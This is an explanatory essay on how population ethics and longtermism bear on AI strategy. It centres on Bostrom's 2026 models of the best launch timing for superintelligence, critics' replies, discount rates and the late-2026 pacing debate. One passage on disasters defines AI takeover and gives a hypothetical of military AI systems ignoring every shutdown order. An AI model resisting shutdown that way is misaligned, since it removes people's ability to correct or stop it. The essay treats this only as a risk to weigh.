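# How population ethics and longtermism change AI strategy

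## The moral assumptions and the AI decisions they affect

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should be a main concern, or the main one, when deciding what to do now. Both matter to AI strategy because advanced AI might greatly lengthen or end the lives of people alive today, and might also determine whether later generations exist and how they live. Two people who agree on every forecast about the technology can still disagree about what to do because one gives moral weight to people the other leaves out.

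Suppose developers must decide whether to delay a much stronger AI system by a year, and everyone accepts some invented figures. If they launch now, there is a 10% chance that the system kills all 8 billion people alive, and otherwise its medicine ends disease and ageing. A year of safety work would cut the risk to 9.5%. But about 170,000 people die every day, a figure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), so about 62 million people would die during the year of delay.

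Someone who counts only the living compares expected deaths among them. Launching now leads to 800 million expected deaths. Waiting leads to about 816 million, which is the 62 million plus 9.5% of everyone left. This person therefore launches now, though the margin is narrow.

Someone who also counts future people would add the lives that survival makes possible. Suppose that survival would mean another 100 billion lives, which is under a thousand years of births at today's rate. Raising the chance of survival by half a percentage point is then worth 500 million lives in expectation. That is far more than the 16 million lives that count against waiting, so this person would wait.

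Someone who cares most about preventing suffering may find that neither calculation helps much in deciding whether to wait the year. Extinction would end suffering along with everything else, so they would worry mostly about what people or machines do with a system that works. They would have a reason to wait if the year would give lawmakers time to protect AI systems that can suffer, and a reason to launch if the delay would give a cruel regime the lead.

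### Whose welfare counts

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. The claim that less pain is better, other things equal, is a small part of one. Greaves argues in *Population axiology* that any plausible moral theory needs an axiology, including theories that forbid some ways of bringing about good outcomes. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to gamble with other people's lives without their consent may still need to know which results of the gamble would be better.

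On the total view, an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it, no matter who has that welfare or when they live. For example, 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each are a better outcome than 5 billion with 90 each. The sum needs a zero point, which is usually the level at which a life becomes worth living. The total view leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. A trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, are a better outcome than 10 billion with 80 each, because their welfare adds up to 1 trillion units instead of 800 billion.

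Ranking outcomes by average welfare would avoid this problem, but it has a result that looks worse. Suppose 100 people have welfare of 80. Adding one person in misery at −20 lowers the average to 79, while adding 100 people with decent lives at 20 lowers it to 50, so the average view ranks the miserable addition higher. The choice between the total and average views matters a great deal for extinction because, as Greaves and Ord point out, the continuation of humanity is extremely important on the total view and a matter of relative indifference on the average view. Several philosophers have also proved impossibility theorems, which show that various sets of conditions cannot all hold together even though each condition seems compelling by itself. The theorems do not show which condition to give up, which is one reason careful people still disagree.

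On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. In AI timing models, these are usually the people alive now. For example, a cure is good because it is good for the patients, but a couple who decide not to have a child do not make the world worse for anyone. The philosopher Jan Narveson, whom Greaves quotes, was "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

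Such views differ over which people matter, and the difference affects much of AI strategy. The narrow version, presentism, counts only people who exist at the time of the choice. Bostrom adopts this stance in his timing model, which compares building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In a reply to a reader of the *Optimal timing for superintelligence* post, Bostrom defended the stance only as a possible component of a more complex view, not as correct all things considered. Greaves objects that if one policy led to a future population in bliss and another to an equally large one in hell, a presentist would have to call the policies equally good as long as nobody alive now would notice the difference.

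Wider versions admit more people:

- Necessitarianism counts everyone who will exist whichever option one picks. A child due next month counts. But a change in AI policy would alter who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations hardly anyone would exist on both paths. For AI timing this version comes out close to the narrow one.
- Actualism counts everyone who will in fact exist. If a large future is coming, its people matter. The awkward part is that the ranking of two options can then depend on which of them actually happens.
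- Harm-minimisation theories compare each person's life in an outcome with the best life that person could have had, and prefer the outcome with the smallest total shortfall. Some versions treat a life of misery as a harm to the person who lives it, and see no harm in never creating a happy one.

Someone who holds that last kind of view might not mind that extinction would prevent future generations from existing, but still worry deeply about a future full of suffering. Holding a person-affecting view therefore doesn't have to mean caring only about the short term.

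Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. For example, an extra healthy year matters more when it goes to someone poor and ill than to someone rich and well. Prioritarianism can be combined with either a total or a person-affecting view, because it concerns how much weight to give each person's benefit and leaves open who counts.

### The long run and the disasters

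A longtermist might work on the rules that govern powerful AI because those rules could still be in force in ten thousand years, even if no one alive today benefited from the work. Longtermists have most wanted to avoid existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of the value the future could have had. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could qualify even if it killed no one. Bostrom's rule of thumb, called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. A follower of maxipok would choose a policy that makes such a catastrophe one percentage point less likely over one that doubles economic growth, reasoning that the lives a long future could hold outweigh the growth. The loss of those potential lives is called "astronomical waste".

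AI might cause disasters other than extinction. In an AI takeover, AI systems with aims their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity. For example, the systems that run a country's armed forces might ignore every order to shut down, and nobody could dislodge them. In power concentration, a person or small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else, as when a president replaces soldiers with obedient machines and then abolishes elections. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far, such as a civilisation that runs trillions of digital minds in constant misery. These disasters can overlap, but either kind of ruler might or might not cause such suffering. People could live comfortably for centuries under an AI takeover that a longtermist would still call an existential catastrophe.

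### Quantities in the timing models

Economists and philosophers who model the timing of AI express these commitments as a few numbers. The mortality hazard is the chance per year that a living person dies. At a constant hazard of 2.5%, a person lives another 40 years on average (1 ÷ 0.025).

The risk-aversion coefficient, gamma, measures how quickly extra income or extra years of life lose value the more one has. In the usual formula, the value of one more unit is proportional to x^(−gamma), where x is the amount one already has. With a gamma of 1, an extra £1,000 is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them. Someone with a gamma of zero would be indifferent to the bet, so refusing it suggests a gamma above zero.

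Tolerable risk is the highest probability of AI-caused extinction at which launching AI is still justified on a given moral view. Suppose that, on some view, a successful launch is worth 100, never launching is worth 40 and extinction is worth nothing. The tolerable risk is then 60%, because a 40% chance of 100 is worth the same as a certain 40. Changing who counts, or how much long life is worth, changes these values and therefore the tolerable risk.

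### Three reasons for discounting

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later benefits are given less weight, for whatever reason. At 3.5%, £100 next year counts as about £97 today, and £100 in thirty years as about £36. The UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* tells officials to use this rate when valuing public projects. The rate is the sum of three parts, each with a separate reason for discounting. The last column below shows how much weight a benefit would keep after a century if only that part applied, at a constant rate.

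| Reason to count a later benefit for less | UK yearly rate | Weight left after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 61% |
| Growing wealth | 2.0% | 14% |
| Catastrophic risk | 1.0% | 37% |

Pure time preference means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later, as when someone cares less about a headache in 2080 than about an identical one tomorrow. The UK guidance cites a range of 0% to 1% as plausible. Even a low rate has a large effect over long periods. At 0.5% a year, a person's welfare a thousand years from now gets less than a hundredth of the weight it would get today. Longtermists therefore need a rate at or very near zero.

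The growing-wealth argument is about money. If people in 2080 are richer, an extra pound will do less for them than it would for someone today, however much their welfare matters. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* likewise uses separate discount factors for well-being and consumption. The British government discounts health at only 1.5% because, according to its *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, the wealth effect is not relevant there. If AI is delayed, much of what living people would lose is health and years of life, so a model that discounts those at an ordinary commercial rate probably understates the loss.

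The remaining reason to discount future benefits is the chance that nobody will be left to receive them. The British 1% is somewhat broader, since the UK government describes it as an allowance for catastrophic and systemic risks that appraisals normally leave out. If it were the yearly chance of extinction, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting the century. A fixed allowance is harmless for most public projects, such as a new railway, because they don't change the risk of catastrophe. A decision about AI may change it, so the model should include the risk as something the policy can raise or lower. Bostrom does this with individual deaths, modeling the mortality hazard separately and using the discount rate only for pure time preference. Counting the same risk in both places would discount the future more than intended.

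### Four decisions, and the pause debate in late 2026

The moral assumptions affect four AI decisions. The first is how fast to develop AI, which means weighing the deaths that faster medical progress might prevent against any safety gained from slower progress. The second is how much money, computing power and talent to move from other uses to safety. Someone who counts future generations has reason to spend more than living people would pay for their own protection. The third is which disaster to prevent first. Someone worried about s-risks may consider extinction a lower priority than some outcomes in which everybody survives. The fourth is when to pause. This is separate from pace because one can want fast progress for years and then a stop of some months just before the most powerful system goes into use, which is roughly the best policy in Bostrom's model.

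Of these, pausing and pace drew most of the public argument in the second half of 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research but did not call for a pause. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves its successors, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei wants to slow down but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Under the speed limit, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Lifland (2026), in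 *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), wanted a full stop. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people and require proof of safeguards before each increase. They did not say what the first limit should be or who would check compliance, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

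People with different aims can still back the same step. The July signers did so even though they do not agree with one another, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate, while Laura Weidinger's comment was about technology that serves the public interest. In the invented example of the year's delay, a slightly larger cut in risk would also have led to agreement. If the extra year cut the risk to 9% instead of 9.5%, expected deaths among the living would fall to about 776 million, and the person who counts only the living would wait too.

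Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that views such as the average view agree with some additive view when there is a large enough background population that our choices do not affect, such as past people and animals. Adding one person with welfare w to a very large population of size N and average welfare a changes the average by about (w − a)/N. Ranking outcomes by the average then amounts to summing w − a over everyone added. So someone who holds the average view might care as much about a large future population as someone who holds the total view, provided that its members would live better than the background average.

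## The case for building superintelligence soon for people alive today

Without a major advance in medicine, nearly everyone alive today will die within a century. For someone who counts only those people, this is the most important fact about when to build superintelligence, because a system that could cure ageing would save more of them the sooner it came. This argument is at least a decade old. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists among one chapter's points that the person-affecting perspective favours speed because advanced technology may save people who would otherwise die in the next century. Bostrom's 2026 paper develops this idea into a series of models for working out how much risk of extinction living people should accept for their own sake and how long they should wait for a safer launch.

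### The surgery analogy and the go/no-go model

Bostrom is partly answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Without superintelligence, people would keep dying of disease and old age and remain exposed to other catastrophes. Other writers have compared building it to Russian roulette, but the analogy is imperfect because a person can safely refuse to play roulette.

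Bostrom therefore prefers the analogy of a patient with advanced heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a small but growing chance each day of a fatal cardiac event. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many more years in better health. Whether and when to have it depends on things like how good life would be afterwards and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Waiting for a better surgeon corresponds to delaying superintelligence while safety research improves.

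The simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Bostrom puts average remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore gives more expected years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

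That figure depends heavily on whether superintelligence would add many centuries of life or only a few decades. If it left the ageing process alone and added only 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the tolerable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year estimate conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. But even a life expectancy of 14,000 years would lift the tolerable risk only from 97.1% to 99.7%.

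The model also allows for a change in the quality of life. If m₀ and m₁ are the mortality hazards before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after, the tolerable risk is 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀). If people gained only 20 years but every year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the tolerable risk would be 67% instead of 33%.

Even the modest versions of this argument justify risks that sound reckless. If people would otherwise live another 40 years on average, a 5% chance of killing everyone would be worth taking for a gain of a little over two years each, because 95% of 42.1 years is about 40. This follows from maximising the expected years of life of people alive today, so anyone who finds it unacceptable has to object to that aim or to the assumption that everyone would share in the gain.

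### How long to wait for a safer launch

Few people who want to delay superintelligence want to delay it forever, and the risk may fall during a delay. Bostrom's next model therefore calculates the best launch date. It assumes that everyone faces a constant mortality hazard of m₀ = 1/40 (2.5%) a year before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful launch. The chance that a launch after t years kills everyone is p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), about 0.105.

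A person's expected remaining years are the years they can expect to live before the launch, plus the chance of surviving until then times the chance that it succeeds times 1,400:

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

If the launch has a 50% risk of killing everyone, a year of progress that cuts the risk by a tenth brings it down to 45%. People also have a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but half of those who die would have been killed by the launch anyway, so these deaths lower the chance of survival by only about 1.25 percentage points, and waiting is clearly better. If the risk is 5%, another year cuts it by only half a point, while deaths before the launch lower the chance of survival by almost 2.4 points, so it is better to launch at once.

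The costs and benefits balance when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is 18.6% at this rate of progress. The best delay is the time the risk takes to fall from p₀ to that level:

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the optimal choice is to launch immediately. With 10% progress a year, this is the case for an initial risk of 5%. An initial risk of 20% gives a delay of about 0.7 years, and 50% gives about 9.4 years. Both delays end in a launch at the same risk of nearly 19%, because the initial risk affects only how long it takes to reach that level.

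In the 50% case, launching today would give each person an expected 700 years, and waiting 9.4 years would raise that to about 910. About a fifth of people alive today would die during the wait.

The table below applies the formula to other rates of progress. Delays are in years, and the last row gives the risk at which anyone who has waited should launch.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
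|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | now | now | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | now | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | now | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Risk at launch after waiting | 69% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

In the row for a 50% risk, the longest delay comes at a middling rate of progress. When safety work removes 1% of the risk a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, which is too little to outweigh the deaths during that year, so there is no reason to wait. When it removes 90% a year, most of the risk is gone within two years and waiting longer would add little. Long delays make sense only between these extremes, where progress is fast enough to justify waiting but slow enough that the work takes many years. That range depends on the starting risk. At 95%, even removing 1% of the risk a year justifies waiting for three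 decades.

If safety work achieves nothing, r is zero and the balancing point returns to 97%, as in the go/no-go model. Above that level, people should never launch.

The best launch date in Bostrom's model depends heavily on the initial risk and the rate of safety progress. He doesn't estimate either, and he regards some of the values he includes as perhaps unrealistically extreme. Two people who both count only the living and agree that the risk is 50% could disagree about whether to launch today or in nine years, because one expects safety research to remove 1% of the risk each year and the other expects 10%. The model supports launching early most firmly when the initial risk is low.

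### Better lives and the declining value of extra years

The case for haste grows only up to a limit as life after superintelligence gets better. With 10% progress a year and no discounting, making that life twice as good raises the risk at which people should launch from 18.6% to 18.9%, and making it infinitely good raises it only to 19.2%. Once life after a launch is worth far more than the years before it, people should maximise their chance of reaching it, which depends on deaths during the wait and on the risk at launch. In most of the later models, Bostrom also gives less weight to later years, which on its own makes waiting more attractive.

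So far, a life of 1,400 years has counted as 35 times as good as one of 40. Many people would probably refuse a coin flip between a doubled life and immediate death, which suggests that they value the extra years less than this. Bostrom models this attitude with a risk-aversion coefficient, gamma, and takes 0.26 as a typical value from health economics. At that value, the longer life is worth about 14 times as much as the shorter one, and a person would accept the gamble only if the chance of a doubled life were at least 60%.

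The effect on AI timing is fairly small. In the go/no-go model, raising gamma from zero to 0.26 lowers the tolerable risk from 97% to about 93%. In the timing model, the same change lengthens the best delay from about 6.7 years to about 8.4 and lowers the risk at launch from 25% to 21%, assuming a 3% discount rate, life that is twice as good after success, and an initial risk of 50% that safety progress cuts by 10% a year.

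Bostrom checks the result with a different curve, where people become more cautious as the prize grows, and finds broadly similar timelines except when the prize is very large. The evidence behind both curves presumably comes from choices about ordinary lifespans, so nobody knows how well either describes attitudes to a life of many centuries. A person who saw almost no value in years beyond a normal lifespan would be much more cautious than these figures imply.

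### A pause once the real system exists

In the models above, people can launch superintelligence whenever they like, but in reality nobody has it yet. Bostrom therefore separates the time until a deployable system exists from any deliberate pause after that. Until the system exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can study the system itself, run it in a confined setting, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and use it to speed up their own work.

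He expects safety progress to be very fast for some weeks or months, then fairly fast for perhaps a year. After that, he expects the easy problems to run out and progress to drop to about its earlier pace for several years, then become very slow.

An example shows why this pattern favours a short pause. Suppose the risk is 20% when the system first exists. Safety work reduces it at a rate of 70% a year for three months, to about 15%, then at 25% a year for the next year, to 11%, and at 5% a year after that. Waiting benefits the living while the risk is above about 8% if progress runs at 25% a year, but only while it is above 32% once progress slows to 5%. They should therefore launch after fifteen months, when the risk is 11%. If progress were 5% a year from the start, they should launch immediately, at a risk of 20%.

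If the risk started at 80%, it would still be about 44% after those fifteen months, and it would make sense to continue the pause into the slow period. In Bostrom's eight scenarios, the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

The same reasoning can favour faster development before the pause. If a year of work with the real system improves safety more than a year without it, people who want a given amount of safety research may prefer to build the system sooner and do more of the research once it exists. When Bostrom lets the decision-maker choose the speed of development as well as the length of the pause, the best launch date is often earlier than the default. In his example, a system that would otherwise take five years to arrive is deployed after 1.3 years. This depends on the burst of safety progress actually happening and on someone being able to hold the system back while it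 lasts. If competition would force an immediate release, speeding up would cut short the slower safety research done beforehand without allowing time for the faster research afterwards.

#### Changes in the death rate

The death rate might also change before the launch. Systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons or set off a major war, and either would raise the expected deaths during a pause. Bostrom thinks deaths are more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly, because new medicines need clinical trials and take years to reach most of the world. In his model, though, doubling the death rate shortens the best pauses only modestly.

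A treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence would favour a later launch. Bostrom imagines that people become confident of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years. They might then sensibly wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because they would face less risk of dying during that wait than during ten years at today's death rates. In the simple timing model, with an initial risk of 50% and 10% progress a year, cutting the death rate to a tenth of today's lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to about 32. *Superintelligence 27*, discussing the earlier book, had already made the general point that people with a person-affecting view should fear existential risk again as soon as society has a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means. The argument for speed therefore depends on superintelligence being by far the best hope of a long life for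 people alive today, and a promising result in ordinary ageing research would weaken it.

#### Testing before launch

The length of a fixed pause can't change in response to what people learn during it. In Bostrom's last model, nobody knows the true risk when the system first exists. It is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone therefore passes four times out of five.

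By the first test, the average of the seven possible risks has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. Repeated tests can separate a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan is now to launch after good results and continue working after bad ones, rather than to set a launch date. For systems that start with a low or moderate risk, this rule typically leads to a launch within a year or two. It does better than any fixed pause, though Bostrom notes that the advantage depends on decision-makers being willing to let the tests change their plans.

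Bostrom summarizes the results as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly towards a deployable system, then be ready to slow down during the final scale-up and release, when extra time is likely to improve safety the most.

### Why the worst off may want it sooner

The figures above are for a person with 40 years left to live. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of it a year, a person with 10 years left should want a delay of about four months, and a person with 60 years left should want nearly 13 years. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes right. So the old, the sick and the poor should usually want an earlier launch than healthy people with comfortable lives, if they consider only their own interests.

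A prioritarian would give extra weight to the wishes of people who are worse off, and so choose an earlier date than the average suggests. This weight is separate from the declining value of extra years. A hundred dollars may do more good for a poor person than for a rich one, but even if it would help both equally, a prioritarian would rather give it to the poor one. In the same way, an extra year can count for more when it goes to someone who would otherwise die young, even if it is no more enjoyable.

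Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their youth does not give them more reason to wait. Life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and accounting for the ages of the people who live there narrows the gap but does not close it.

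It is less clear how a person's age should affect their priority. Treating people with the fewest years left as worse off gives extra weight to the old and favors an earlier launch, while treating those who have lived the fewest years so far as worse off gives extra weight to the young and favors a later one. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a condition that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less. Judging who is worse off by total lifespan avoids this result, since both people would die at 30 without the medicine.

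In rich countries, the whole-life measure again gives priority to older people. If life expectancy keeps rising as it has, people of about 80 have the shortest expected total lives, because the young have decades of medical progress ahead of them and centenarians have already outlived most people. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the pattern, and Bostrom admits that the result isn't obvious. He also doesn't calculate how much earlier a prioritarian should launch. The extra argument from total lifespan is much less secure than the claim that the sick and the poor have more to gain from speed, which is fairly secure.

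People also care about one another. An old woman might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom guesses that these concerns roughly cancel out.

#### The full cup

The main opposing view Bostrom discusses is one he calls the "full cup". On this view, dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond that age adds little, just as pouring more into a full cup adds nothing. This differs from the common idea that everybody deserves a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, someone with that idea could say that everybody deserved 500 years, but on the full-cup view the limit would stay near 70.

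The view favours a later launch because it gives little weight to years lived after 70. This removes most of the value of a 1,400-year life. It also makes the young the worse-off group, since they may not reach 70 and the old already have. An early launch is then more dangerous for the young in particular, because they could lose their years before 70, while people over 70 have little at stake either way.

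A 30-year-old might expect to live 37 of the 40 years before turning 70, while a successful launch would secure all 40. If only years before 70 count, the tolerable risk is 1 − 37/40, or 7.5%. If superintelligence would also make each of those years twice as good, the tolerable risk rises to about 54%. Bostrom likewise notes that better lives would remain an important benefit on this view. A full-cup view therefore greatly lowers the tolerable risk only when combined with modest expectations about how much life would improve.

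Bostrom objects that people who hold this view confuse old age with the problems that usually come with it. Extra years at 85 may seem to have little value because they now tend to bring illness, loneliness and lost independence. Superintelligence might restore youthful health and let friends and family live longer too. If it did, it is hard to see why extra years should lose their value at 70.

He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, and the people making decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted the time. The study is good evidence that very old and ill people often want to go on living, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone would want another thousand years. Someone who holds the full-cup view could accept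 the findings by setting the limit at age 90 or 100.

### What Bostrom does not claim

The paper leaves future generations for later work. It also sets aside what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status. He considers them relevant and important, but thinks including them would obscure simpler points. Because of these omissions, the 97% figure doesn't mean that humanity should accept a 97% risk of extinction once everything of value is counted.

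The risk in the models is the chance that everyone dies or, more generally, the expected share of people killed, rather than the probability that AI has the wrong aims. Since AI with the wrong aims might leave many people alive, Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of building such a system could be higher than the tolerable risk of death, plausibly as high as 100% on the model's assumptions. This assumes that the survivors would enjoy the long, healthy lives that a successful launch would bring. Counting them as saved would be a mistake if they lived as prisoners or in constant pain, and the models don't include outcomes worse than death.

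Bostrom also declines to endorse any policy. Nobody can just choose the launch date, and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He thinks the analysis is relevant to measures that slow AI as a side effect, such as limits on chip exports or taxes on data centres, because it helps to know whether the delay is welcome. Of the kinds of pause he compares, he finds one relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses its head start to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, so the fifteen-month pause in the worked case would be too long for the leader to manage alone.

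## Why concern for people alive today can also favour caution

Bostrom's models measure what living people would gain from superintelligence in quality-adjusted years of life. Most of his critics accept the arithmetic but dispute his assumptions. Some say that living people want more than long and pleasant lives, and others doubt that superintelligence is the only way to get such lives. Separately, economists and philosophers who also leave out future generations have argued for spending much more on safety than governments do now.

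### What living people want besides long lives

In a comment on Bostrom's post, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. A count of quality-adjusted years includes none of these preferences. Bostrom agreed that people have them, but he answered the point about children by repeating that people's concern for their parents favours less caution. He deferred the wish for humanity's survival to a separate analysis, which he has not written.

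Nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue, because hardly anyone wants it to end. Even a weak wish for this can shift the launch date considerably. Another reader of Bostrom's post reran the simple timing model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations.

In the case with a 50% starting risk and 10% progress a year, people who care only about how long they themselves live wait 9.4 years and expect to live about 910 years. If they would accept 10% less, or about 819 years, they could wait 19.6 years and launch at a risk of 6.3% instead of 18.6%. Giving up 1% would allow a wait of about 12 years and a risk of about 14%. Near the best date, expected lifespan changes very little from one year to the next, so the first few years of extra caution reduce it only slightly. Later years reduce it more. About 39% of people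 alive today would die during a wait of 19.6 years, compared with 21% during a wait of 9.4 years.

As evidence that people would make that sacrifice, one reader pointed to climate rules that look decades ahead and nuclear waste policies meant to last centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on these than on amenities for the current population, and that public debt may leave later generations worse off overall. He is probably right about the spending, but he gave a weaker answer to the reader's other point, that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive ends their days happily. The longer waits above require only a mild preference against extinction.

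Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, likewise complains that Bostrom counts well-being and largely ignores preferences. He suspects that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would take for a life of 1,000 years, would think the question absurd and would not accept even 1%. This is a plausible guess, but he cites no survey to support it. He would want informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom never mentions consent.

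Requiring consent to launch but not to wait favours waiting by assumption, because the people who would die during the wait have not consented to it either. This asymmetry is defensible if killing people is worse than letting them die of old age. But that is a claim about which acts are permissible, and someone could accept both it and all of Bostrom's figures.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, making the bold claim that humanity should hurry and retreating, when challenged, to the modest claim that hurrying follows from a particular moral stance. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper this way, and Bostrom conceded that they might. The complaint does not affect whether the calculations are right, but it has some basis in the text, because Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" in his conclusions without repeating there that a different moral view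 might call for a different one.

### A gamble for everyone or certain death for most

The risk in Bostrom's models can also stand for the expected share of people killed, so a reader of his post offered a counterexample. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they have now. The go/no-go calculation would therefore favour launching, although almost everyone would call that monstrous.

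The reader then argued that a 97% chance of killing everybody is worse still for anyone who cares even slightly about the future. About 240 million people would survive the massacre and could have children and rebuild, while a failed gamble would leave nobody to do so. It would therefore be strange to accept the gamble but refuse the massacre.

Bostrom answered that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable, since the simple model leaves out distribution and the declining value of extra years of life. He added that actively killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology proceed, and that a lottery would leave people with very unequal lives.

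These are good answers to the 97% case, but the same problem arises at lower risks. Allowing for the declining value of extra years reduces the tolerable risk only to about 93%. In the timing example, people launch at a risk of 18.6%, which in expected years of life is equivalent to certain death for nearly a fifth of them. Anyone who refuses to launch at that risk needs a reason other than expected years of life. Concern for equality would favour the gamble over the certain deaths, since everyone shares the same fate. A rule against killing might exclude both. Concern for humanity's survival counts specifically against the gamble, and is the reason most likely to make someone want a lower risk before launch.

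### How much depends on life extension

If superintelligence neither lengthened nor improved anyone's life, no risk of extinction would be worth taking for the sake of people alive today. The case for taking such a risk therefore depends heavily on the premise that superintelligence would extend lives, but different doubts about that premise have very different effects.

If a successful launch of superintelligence has only a chance s of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them with 40, the tolerable risk is 1 − 40/(40 + 1,360s). If a successful launch would certainly give people 1,400 years, but ordinary medicine has a chance q of doing the same for people alive today, the tolerable risk is (1 − q) × 97%.

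| Chance of long life | Tolerable risk if only superintelligence might provide it | Tolerable risk if ordinary medicine might provide it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 96% |
| 10% | 77% | 87% |
| 50% | 94% | 49% |
| 90% | 97% | 10% |

Doubting that superintelligence would defeat ageing changes the tolerable risk little unless the doubt is close to certainty. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity* thought that current laws would probably forbid treatments such as tiny repair robots in the body, but that the laws might change fast and dying people would probably accept the treatment. Even if such obstacles left only a 10% chance of long life, the tolerable risk would be 77%.

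That robustness is also a reason for suspicion. One objection to Bostrom's post was that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a very small chance of immortality. The first row of the table supports this objection, because there a 1% chance of a very long life is enough to justify a 25% risk of killing everyone. Most people would take that as a sign that adding up expected years has gone wrong.

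The prospects of ordinary medicine matter much more. Each percentage point of probability that ageing research would succeed without superintelligence lowers the tolerable risk by about one percentage point. Yet Bostrom models safety progress in eight scenarios and gives no estimate of that probability for the next 20 or 40 years. A reader complained about this omission, and seems to be right.

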